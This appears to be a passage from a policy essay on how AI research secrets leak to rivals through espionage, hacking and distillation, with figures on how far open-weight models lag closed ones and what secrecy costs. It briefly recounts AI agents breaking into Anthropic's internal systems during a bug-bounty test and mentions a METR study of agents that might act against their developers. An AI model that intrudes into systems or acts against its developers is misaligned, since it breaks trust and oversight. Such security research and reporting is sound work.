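The RAND team listed 44 methods of attack. Most came from an earlier RAND study of model weights, but six were new, mainly because people can pass on an insight, unlike model weights, by talking or learn it by looking at a screen. The experts consistently ranked spying through people as the most serious threat, and they also worried about accidental leaks by employees. Some computer attacks scored highly too, including attacks through third-party software. Several methods seemed feasible even for amateurs, because they depend on the defender's mistakes more than on the attacker's skill.

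These ratings describe what attackers could do, not how often they succeed. Still, a company that spends its whole security budget on computers would leave some of the easiest routes open.

The researchers defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of attack | Examples of added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Monitoring of important devices |
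| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments, screening of new staff |
| 4 | Leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated networks, strict rules on travel |
| 5 | The strongest states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Government-style vetting, no remote work on insights |

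The sizes describe outside groups. A disloyal researcher has little money but belongs in level 3 because they already have access. From level 2 upwards, compartmentalisation becomes stricter at each level and hinders the research more. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about expensive physical protection, such as soundproof rooms. Most of those from the intelligence world considered it essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was worth the money.

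### Thefts and break-ins

The best-documented case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. For almost a year from May 2022, he copied confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a young Chinese company offered him a job as chief technology officer a few months after he began copying, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. One of his company's documents mentioned Google's computing platform and contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

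In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, as the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced. In August the judge threw out the seven counts of economic espionage because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The seven counts of trade-secret theft stood. In September he received a sentence of one day less than a year, NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. He is appealing, and in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

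Ding was still working at Google seven months after his last upload, so he had plenty of time to use what he took. But it is unclear whether either Chinese company ever built such a system. Unlike a short algorithmic insight, the files ran to thousands of pages and were most useful to somebody who already had thousands of AI chips.

On 30 September 2026, staff found a recording device behind a television in an OpenAI executive conference room. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that OpenAI used its own AI models to help trace the device to an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and then fired him. Police arrested him on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to intercepting private conversations, and his trial is set for 20 January 2027 (Constantin 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

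Nobody has charged Alfozan with espionage. In November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, and a judge ordered his release on bail. But The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes a prosecutor as saying that Alfozan's computer contained trade-secret material and that one of his devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings. OpenAI saw no sign that he had improperly taken model weights or source code, but a meeting can reveal an insight without either.

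Cathedral, the security startup that broke into Anthropic's systems in October, was looking for weaknesses under a programme in which Anthropic rewards people who report them. Its human researchers tried for a few days without success, then used AI agents, which got in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic said that they did not reach its source code or model weights, and that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It also accused the startup of breaking the programme's rules.

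Ideas can escape through stolen messages. Helen Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she said that an attacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and extracted information about how the company develops its technology. She described algorithmic secrets as often no longer than a few sentences. Suppliers can lose valuable material too. In spring 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American AI companies.

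### Checking a forecast against 2026

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated that the most important algorithmic insights from a month of research would fit into ten kilobytes of text. A thief who obtained one kilobyte, or about 170 words, would have a useful share of them. Stealing a leading model's weights would mean copying about two terabytes. Dean called the difference roughly a millionfold, but two terabytes is about two billion times one kilobyte.

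Dean estimated that about 1,000 people at the leading American company had broad access to its insights at the end of 2024. He assumed that five of them, or 0.5%, were passing information to China, as willing spies or under pressure. That percentage roughly matched the share of Soviet spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project. He expected 2,000 people to have access by December 2026, and 20 of them, or 1%, to be compromised.

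In a poll that Dean used, ten people gave an average estimate of 51% for the chance that at least one of 200 leading researchers on an American government project would be a spy, even if the government tried to keep spies out. If each researcher is equally likely to be a spy, that implies a chance of about 0.36% per researcher. The answers are similar, but both are guesses, and the poll's sample is very small.

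Dean thought that by the end of 2026 the leading American company could protect its weights from criminal groups and disloyal insiders, but its insights only from lone professionals. The events of October fit this fairly well. An insider allegedly recorded meetings at one leading company, and AI agents read messages at another, but neither company reported losing weights. This is weak support because there is no sign that either intruder seriously tried to take the weights. Cathedral's agents also reached business systems, which may have contained few research secrets.

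His figure of 20 compromised people is harder to check. Neither Ding's case nor Alfozan's confirms any of them, but a competent spy doesn't appear in court records, and the security officers at Los Alamos caught none of the spies there. The news in 2026 could have been the same whether the real total was zero or 20.

Dean focused on theft, hacking and spying, and did not forecast how much rivals would gain from distillation. By late 2026, the largest public allegations were about distillation.

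### Distillation

In distillation, one model learns to imitate another's answers. Google researchers introduced the method under this name in 2015, and companies routinely use it on their own models. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into cheaper and faster versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of service.

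In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI said in September that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which is more useful for training than final answers alone. It linked more than 15,000 users to the activity and traced a core group to people connected with Moonshot. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and that nobody has independently published the server logs or training data that could settle the question.

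Three American security agencies went further in a joint warning in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Dean had expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around the middle of 2026, but the warning still treats them as separate businesses.

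Toner, by contrast, had argued in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies followed American ones so closely. She saw strong evidence that they were distilling American models and that it helped them, but she considered other factors at least as important, including their researchers' own inventions and other ways of acquiring secrets. She explained that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot be used to steal a whole model.

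A rough calculation supports her point about the method's limits. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), the total would be 16 billion tokens, less than 1% of the trillions of words used to train a leading model. The distilled examples therefore can't replace most of the training data. They may still be very valuable in the later stages of training, when developers use much smaller amounts of carefully chosen data to teach particular skills.

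The agencies may have secret evidence that Toner lacked. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can make distillation central to its strategy and still get most of its progress from other work. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industry but cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. A developer could measure the benefit directly by training the same model with and without the distilled examples, but the companies accused have little reason to publish such a comparison.

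The leak model doesn't describe distillation well, because distillation can transfer an ability without the idea behind it. A follower may train its model to imitate the leader's answers to difficult mathematical questions without knowing how the leader trained its own model to find them. The follower's products then improve, while the leader keeps most of its idea lead. When the leader releases its next model, the follower has to distil again.

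Companies can also make distillation harder. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected from Claude by about 90% to 99%. People quoted in press reports said the Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If so, a follower's progress depends mainly on the least protected of the leading models, and one company can't stop distillation by protecting only its own models.

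### What a large spying effort gained

The AI cases are too few and too recent to show how much a follower gains from stolen technology, but the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson (2020) measured this for East Germany in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*. They used the East German foreign intelligence service's records, from 1970 to 1989, of the material its informants supplied. They matched this information to sectors of the economy and tested whether East German productivity caught up faster in the sectors that received more of it. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from given amounts of labour and capital.

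East Germany's gap with West Germany narrowed more in industries that received more stolen information. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger, though East Germany was still well behind after two decades of it. The estimate needs some caution because spies may have concentrated on industries that were about to improve anyway, but the result held when the economists accounted for other ways technology could have reached the East.

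Most of the benefit came from a relatively small number of high-quality reports, and sectors that were already close to the West German level benefited more. Leading Chinese AI companies resemble those sectors more than a backward industry, so stolen insights might help them more than they helped the average East German sector.

### Reasons to expect faster leaks

A spy in a faster laboratory has more to report, as Fuchs did at Los Alamos. Dean estimates that even if research became ten times faster, a useful share of a month's insights would come to only about ten kilobytes, or 1,700 words. But if the spy passes on the same share of a larger total, the leak rate doesn't rise, because each secret is no more likely to escape than before.

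AI could make that happen by helping intruders. In Cathedral's case, AI agents succeeded in hours after skilled people had failed for days. AI might also help intruders use what they steal. Soviet intelligence collected thousands of pages on the atomic bomb, and scientists had to work out which were useful and true. A modern agency that copied a company's messages could have AI find the few sentences that matter and then test the ideas. If a handful of items provides most of the value, as in East Germany, sorting the material better could help an agency as much as stealing more of it.

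Defenders have AI too, and the leader's may be better than the attacker's. In Dean's scenario, China's hacking falls behind during 2027 partly because its AI is weaker, and he tentatively expects defence to have the advantage in the long run. One successful intrusion into business software is weak evidence against his view. But an attacker needs to find only one weakness in the many systems the leader has to protect, some of which belong to its suppliers.

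States also have more reason to steal from a company as its lead grows. A state that would spend $10 million on stealing from a company with a small lead might spend $1 billion if it feared that the company's technology could dominate the world. Dean's estimate of the share of compromised employees doubles from 0.5% to 1% because of growing interest from national security agencies. But even if he is right, that increase is far less than tenfold.

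### Reasons to expect slower leaks

Dean expected companies to restrict access to their secrets quickly in 2027, as AI did more of the research. In his forecast, the number of employees with broad access falls from 2,000 in December 2026 to 300 in April 2027 and 100 in December 2027, when none of them is compromised. How much this helps depends on how small the groups become. If each person has the same independent chance of being a spy, the chance that a secret is known to at least one is as follows:

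| People who know the secret | If 0.5% are spies | If 1% are spies |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 20 | 10% | 18% |

Cutting access from 2,000 people to 200 removes nine tenths of the expected spies, but a company would probably still have at least one. Most of the benefit comes from then limiting each secret to perhaps 20 people, so that one spy can no longer see everything. Dean's forecast of no spies among the last 100 therefore requires either good luck or much better vetting.

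Replacing people with AI could create another weakness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI assistant with wide access might show employees information that people in their compartment aren't supposed to see. If a company stopped sharing its secrets with 1,900 people but gave one poorly controlled AI system access to every secret, it might gain very little security.

Companies can also use AI to monitor the people who remain. OpenAI said the engineer had planted the device only a few days before staff found it, while Ding copied files for almost a year. This comparison makes modern monitoring look better than it is, because hiding a device in an office is riskier than copying files, and the dozens of recorded meetings suggest that OpenAI may have missed earlier recordings. Detection would also have to keep getting faster. If research becomes ten times faster, a spy caught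 after three days will already have seen what used to be a month's work.

Recruiting a spy takes time, because somebody has to find a suitable person and win their trust. In RAND's description of a major state operation, a standard effort has a year and a top-priority one has several years. A rival that starts only when the leader's research becomes ten times faster could miss what would previously have been ten years of progress before its first report arrives. But this delay gives little protection against spies who are already in place. A rival that expects research to accelerate has good reason to recruit them early, perhaps years before they have anything important to report.

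### How much faster?

On this evidence, Kokotajlo's guess looks reasonable for leaks through careless talk and spies. Faster discoveries by computers don't make people gossip ten times more often, and companies will probably share important secrets with fewer people. The guess looks less safe for computer intrusion, where AI carries out the attacks and may soon do so very cheaply.

In the leak model, the number of secrets a leader holds depends heavily on how much more effective computer intrusion becomes. Suppose that, leaving rediscovery aside, people and intrusion each reveal a given secret with a chance of 1/24 a month, or 1/12 together. A leader making ten private discoveries a month then holds 120 secrets. Now suppose its research becomes ten times faster and it halves the leaks through people by restricting access. If intrusion becomes three times more effective, the total leak rate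 rises by 75%, and the leader's stock grows to about 690 secrets. If intrusion becomes ten times more effective, the leak rate rises more than fivefold, and the stock reaches only about 230. In the second case, intrusion causes about 95% of the leaks, so restricting access further would hardly reduce the total.

If all progress is in-house, the leader's clock-time lead falls from 12 months to about seven in the first case and to just over two in the second. These numbers are invented, and a company that kept its best insights off ordinary business systems could keep a considerably longer lead.

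Distillation would speed up for a different reason. Each new model the leader sells gives followers a better teacher, so if the leader released improved models ten times as often, followers could improve their own models more often too. But they would need enough chips to retrain that quickly, and they could not learn from a model the leader never let them use.

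## How far behind are the followers in AI?

Researchers can measure how long rivals take to match an AI company's models, although nobody can count the secrets that leave the company. They usually compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the best closed models are American, while most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Recent estimates put the open-weight models two to ten months behind.

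### From scores to months

Researchers turn test scores into a lag in months by finding when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. For example, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

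These scores have margins of error of several points, so Epoch treats an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If Gemini 3 Pro's lead of about two points is too small to count, the lag starts with the next clearly better model. If that was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3 on 5 February, Kimi K2.6 was two and a half months behind.

Epoch AI repeated the comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. The lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher score. The average gap was 8 points. Epoch has also found that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so a rise of 8 points takes almost seven months. The six-month figure therefore seems closer to what people normally mean by catching up.

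In October 2025, Epoch AI had reported an average lag of about three months since January 2023. The exact estimate was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, so the later rise to four months may be noise. The lag also varied widely over that period. In mid-2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B scored about as well as the best closed model. By December, DeepSeek's V3 was almost ten months behind, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index. DeepSeek's R1, released a month later, was only about four months behind OpenAI's o1.

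### The lag depends on the test

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model passed each of a series of scores. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers of open-weight models may train on material that resembles the public tests, which would make their models look better than they are. The private figure could be somewhat too high, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which may set the models up badly.

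Followers are further behind in some skills than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model for cyber skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months.

In September 2026, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models. Mozilla based the estimate on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. It calculated that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open-weight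 models would catch up in roughly a year. But the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag had been growing since January 2025, so neither trend is a safe basis for a forecast.

The newest figures come from the AI engineer Sebastian Raschka, who published *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* in December 2026. He counts from the day a model's weights became public and uses a single version of one index, because scores from different versions aren't comparable. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that the major open-weight models were mostly two to six months behind when they came out. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December that last lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

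| Test | Period | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Many benchmarks combined | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
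| Many benchmarks combined, another index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, whereas the clock-time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. The two are equal if the follower repeats the leader's progress at the same pace. If the leader has just sped up and the follower can't, the clock-time lead is longer, and nobody will know its length until the follower gets there.

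### Gaps among the leading companies

The companies with the best closed models are closer to one another. By Epoch's scores, the lead passed from Google to OpenAI in December 2025, back to Google in February 2026, and to OpenAI again in March. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April, scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 had two months earlier. Many of these differences are smaller than the margins of error.

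At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 60 on another index. The best public models from its American rivals Google and Anthropic scored 57, and the best open-weight models scored 54, twice as far behind. But GPT-5.5 was only a week old, and when companies are this close, their ranking depends a good deal on who released a model most recently.

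Chinese companies also sell closed models, which could be better than the ones they give away. In April 2026 the closed models were apparently not much better, if at all. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on Epoch's index, slightly less than the open Kimi K2.6, which came out on the same day.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public scores can miss the real leader. Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model from February to June 2026, while OpenAI and Google led on those scores. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that the delay probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic calculated that an early version of Mythos was 5.8 points above the trend of its previous models, which had gained 13.6 points a year. That is about five months of extra progress.

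Mythos was not the only case. Axios reported in November 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. Epoch gives unreleased models as one reason its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low.

Followers hold models back too, as DeepMind did for a year after overtaking GPT-3. Comparing public models gives the right lag if the leader and the follower wait equally long before releasing them, and understates it only if the leader waits longer. The leader probably does wait longer now, because it has more to lose from distillation and its strongest models need more safety work, while a company that gives its weights away gains customers and attention by releasing them quickly. The true lag could therefore be several months longer than the lag between public models, but nobody outside the companies knows how many.

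### Why a lag is not a count of secrets

A follower can know all the leader's methods and still be behind because it has too few chips. With enough chips, it can also catch up without learning any of them. Suppose the leader's secret methods halve the computing power it needs to train a model. A follower with twice as many chips will match the leader without knowing those methods, so its lag is zero.

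Epoch's estimates of computing power show how misleading a lag can be. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, almost six months after GPT-5, and scored only 1.8 points lower. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train it and, more speculatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, or eleven times as many. If better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months, six months of progress should have saved Moonshot only about 40%. Moonshot's methods would have to be far ahead of OpenAI's to explain the rest of the gap. More likely, the estimate for GPT-5 is wrong, Moonshot's model does better on benchmarks than in real work, or Moonshot had learned from other companies' models through distillation.

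*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the effects of newer data and newer training recipes on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of a publicly known recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newer data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes by a factor of only 3.7.

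Their models were tiny by the leading companies' standards, and their tests were fairly easy. But if the result holds for large models, much of a leader's advantage may lie in its data. Some of that advantage is still secret know-how, such as a good way of filtering web pages. The rest is material that a rival could buy or collect without learning anything from the leader.

### Has progress sped up?

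Kokotajlo asked what happens to a lead when research accelerates, and by late 2026 there was good evidence that this was happening. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

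Staff who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Progress only doubled, so either they overestimated their gains or much of the extra work did little to improve the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed on some points and that Anthropic's redactions prevented the team from publishing more detailed estimates.

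The speed-up is much harder to see from outside. METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in April 2024, when the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast. Companies turned to reasoning models at about the same time. Epoch AI also compared four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three.

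OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, which measures how badly they predict unseen text, here OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the data for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes most of this to long-term investments in research and computing and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

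AI progress as a whole has probably not sped up sevenfold. Pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress before 2026. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, below o3, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The loss fell slowly in those years partly because OpenAI was improving its models in other ways.

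The measurements may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). But developers test on different texts, so the curves don't show how many months one company is behind another.

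### What a steady lag would mean

Suppose a follower stays four months behind while the leader's rate of progress doubles from 14 points a year to 28. The gap in capability also doubles, from 4.7 points to 9.3, because the leader now makes twice as much progress in four months.

In the leak model, if research becomes twice as fast while the leak rate and the in-house share stay the same, the lag holds steady and the gap widens. If the leak rate doubles too, the lag eventually falls to two months and the gap stays at 4.7 points. A steady lag would therefore support Kokotajlo's guess about leaks, and a halved lag would count against it.

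The available figures are mixed on whether the lag is shrinking. DeepSeek's V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while most major open-weight models since the acceleration of 2024 have been two to six months behind. This suggests a shrinking lag, but followers also had more time to acquire chips and skilled staff. Epoch's average then rose slightly, from three months to four, so the lag looks roughly steady. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind in November 2026, but one model is not enough to show that the lag is getting shorter again.

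The data permit only a very rough test. Epoch's interval for the earlier period, 1.1 to 5.3 months, includes lags of both two and four months. Epoch's later period ended in May 2026, before Anthropic had trained the three unreleased models that make the acceleration clear. A rise in distillation or a shortage of chips could also change the lag without any change in the leak rate. Even in the leak model, the lead in clock time drops as soon as research speeds up and takes months to recover, so a short lag in late 2026 might be temporary.

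A better test would use the internal scores of a leader and a follower, dated to when training ended, for at least a year before and after the acceleration. METR has seen such scores for Anthropic but would also need them from a company like Moonshot.

### How long would a follower need if the leader stopped?

The economist Li Gan takes a more theoretical approach in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In his model the follower advances each month by

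*a* + δ*G*

where *a* is its own research, *G* is the gap to the leader, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month. If the leader stops and *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ

Suppose a follower is 100 ideas and six months behind the leader, and is keeping pace. It must be gaining about 16.7 ideas a month. Say 13.3 of them come from the leader by diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. If the leader stops finding new ideas, diffusion brings in fewer each month as the gap closes. The follower still lacks about 31 ideas after six months, and takes twelve months in total to catch up.

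None of the figures in Gan's full model, in which research accelerates, were measured. The scenario in the table below comes from the AI Futures Project.

| Figure | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's lag | 6 months | Assumed, from the scenario |
| Time to catch a leader that stops | 12 months | Assumed, from the scenario |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed |
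| Share of the gap that diffusion closes | 10.6% a month | Fitted to the lag and catch-up time |
| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | 81% | Implied by the model |

The result depends heavily on the assumed lag. In the simple version of the model, if catching up still takes twelve months, a four-month lag implies that 94% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and an eight-month lag implies 58%. The measured lags of open-weight models cover this range and more. Nobody has measured the catch-up time, because the leaders have never all stopped at once for long enough.

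Gan's model also can't show whether ideas will spread faster when research speeds up, because it holds δ at 10.6% a month. If AI helped followers copy twice as fast, the follower in the example would catch up in about eight months instead of twelve.

Additional computing power would help the follower even more. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind, but with as many chips as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. If both sides paused research but kept buying chips, and the follower secretly resumed after two years, the extra chips would let it reach the leader's position in only 5.7 months, even though the gap had not changed and no secret had leaked during the pause.

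The model predicts that a follower that gets four fifths of its progress from the leader would slow down sharply soon after the leader does, which could be checked. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but that delay is probably too short to have a visible effect, and followers can still learn from OpenAI and Google.

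## What does secrecy cost, and should AI research be kept secret?

A leader that wants its followers to learn less has to restrict what its own employees know and whom they talk to. This slows its research and leaves outsiders with less evidence about whether the research is dangerous. Some people think AI companies should guard their methods like weapons designs anyway, while others want nearly all AI research to be public.

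### How compartments slow research

Teams that can't talk to each other repeat each other's work. Suppose one of ten approaches to a problem works, and a team needs a month to try each one. Five teams that divide up the approaches will find the right one after 1.5 months on average. If the teams are in separate compartments and each tries the approaches in random order, the first success takes about 2.2 months on average. Security rules may then forbid the successful team from telling the others.

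Secret work also has fewer critics. Ajeya Cotra of METR describes an example on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Four AI companies gave METR confidential information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the danger that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. For months, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all of it. When the group could talk to more of its peers, many new considerations came up. In a separate exercise, METR's first attempt to test a company's safeguards from the inside, only one METR employee knew the details, and he spent three weeks hiding them in meetings with his own manager. METR evaluates AI and doesn't build it, but researchers in small, secret groups at AI companies presumably miss useful criticism in the same way.

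Strict secrecy can make recruitment harder too. Scientists build their reputations on published work, and Bostrom has suggested that AI companies publish partly to attract them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants much tighter security, with companies constantly monitoring their researchers, testing their integrity and giving them less freedom to leave. Some good researchers would refuse a job on those terms, and vetting would exclude others.

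In the leak model, tighter security enlarges the leader's stock of secrets only if it cuts the leak rate by a larger percentage than it cuts research. In the earlier example, people and rediscovery each have a 1/12 chance of revealing a secret each month. If perfect security stopped every leak through people, the leak rate would halve, and the leader would have more secrets even if its research slowed by 40%.

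When everyone's research is ten times faster, rediscovery accounts for ten elevenths of the secrets the leader loses, so perfect security reduces the rate of loss by only 9%. If that security also slows the leader's research by 10%, the leader ends up with 108 secrets instead of 109. But if the follower's research has only doubled in speed, the same security raises the leader's stock from 400 secrets to 540. Security is therefore worth much more to a leader whose rivals lack comparable AI.

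### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) measures some of the costs of secrecy using more than 11,000 inventions that the US Patent Office ordered their inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The office suspended each patent application, and the inventor could not appeal the order or, without permission, tell anyone about the invention. From 1941, the penalties for disobeying included up to two years in prison. The orders covered about one application in 25 overall, but between a quarter and a third of those in computing and communications, including radar, from 1942 to 1944. The office lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

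Gross first compared companies' patenting before and after the war and found that companies that had received more secrecy orders in a field were more likely to leave it. In the late 1940s, a company whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there than a similar company with hardly any secret applications. The difference was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. For companies with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the difference was 67 points at first and 40 points later.

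Some of these companies may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross doubts that this explains the result. If it did, large companies should have reacted most, because they find it easier to rely on secrecy. More probably, small companies that could neither patent nor sell their inventions moved their research elsewhere, and some never moved it back.

Gross then looked at whether other inventors built on the secret work. Because nearly all the orders ended together, an invention from 1940 usually stayed secret for years and one from 1945 only for months. He compared secret patents with open ones of the same type and year, and checked whether any later patent cited them. Among companies without contracts from the government's wartime research office, the secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to be cited. Those from 1945 were about 6 points more likely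 to be cited, which the selection of important inventions for secrecy helps explain.

Most of the missing citations would have come from patents that other people filed three or four years after the original. Later inventors cited the long-secret patents about as often as the others. Gross concludes that secrecy deprived the country of a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people forget the ideas permanently.

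The orders also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. He found about a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 he found no clear difference between the two groups.

There is good evidence that the secrecy orders prevented publication. After 1945, new technical words from secret patents suddenly became more common in books and other patents, compared with new words from open patents. This can't rule out spying, because a foreign government would be unlikely to publish what it had stolen.

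These orders were harsher than the secrecy an AI company chooses for itself, since the company can still sell the use of a secret method. Inventors with government research contracts had a customer and could ask permission to share their inventions with suppliers, and Gross found no clear loss among them. He also notes that the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war, so the total damage may have been limited. The missing follow-on inventions are more relevant to AI. A leader may want to stop rivals from building on its ideas, but then it can't use what they would have published.

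### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

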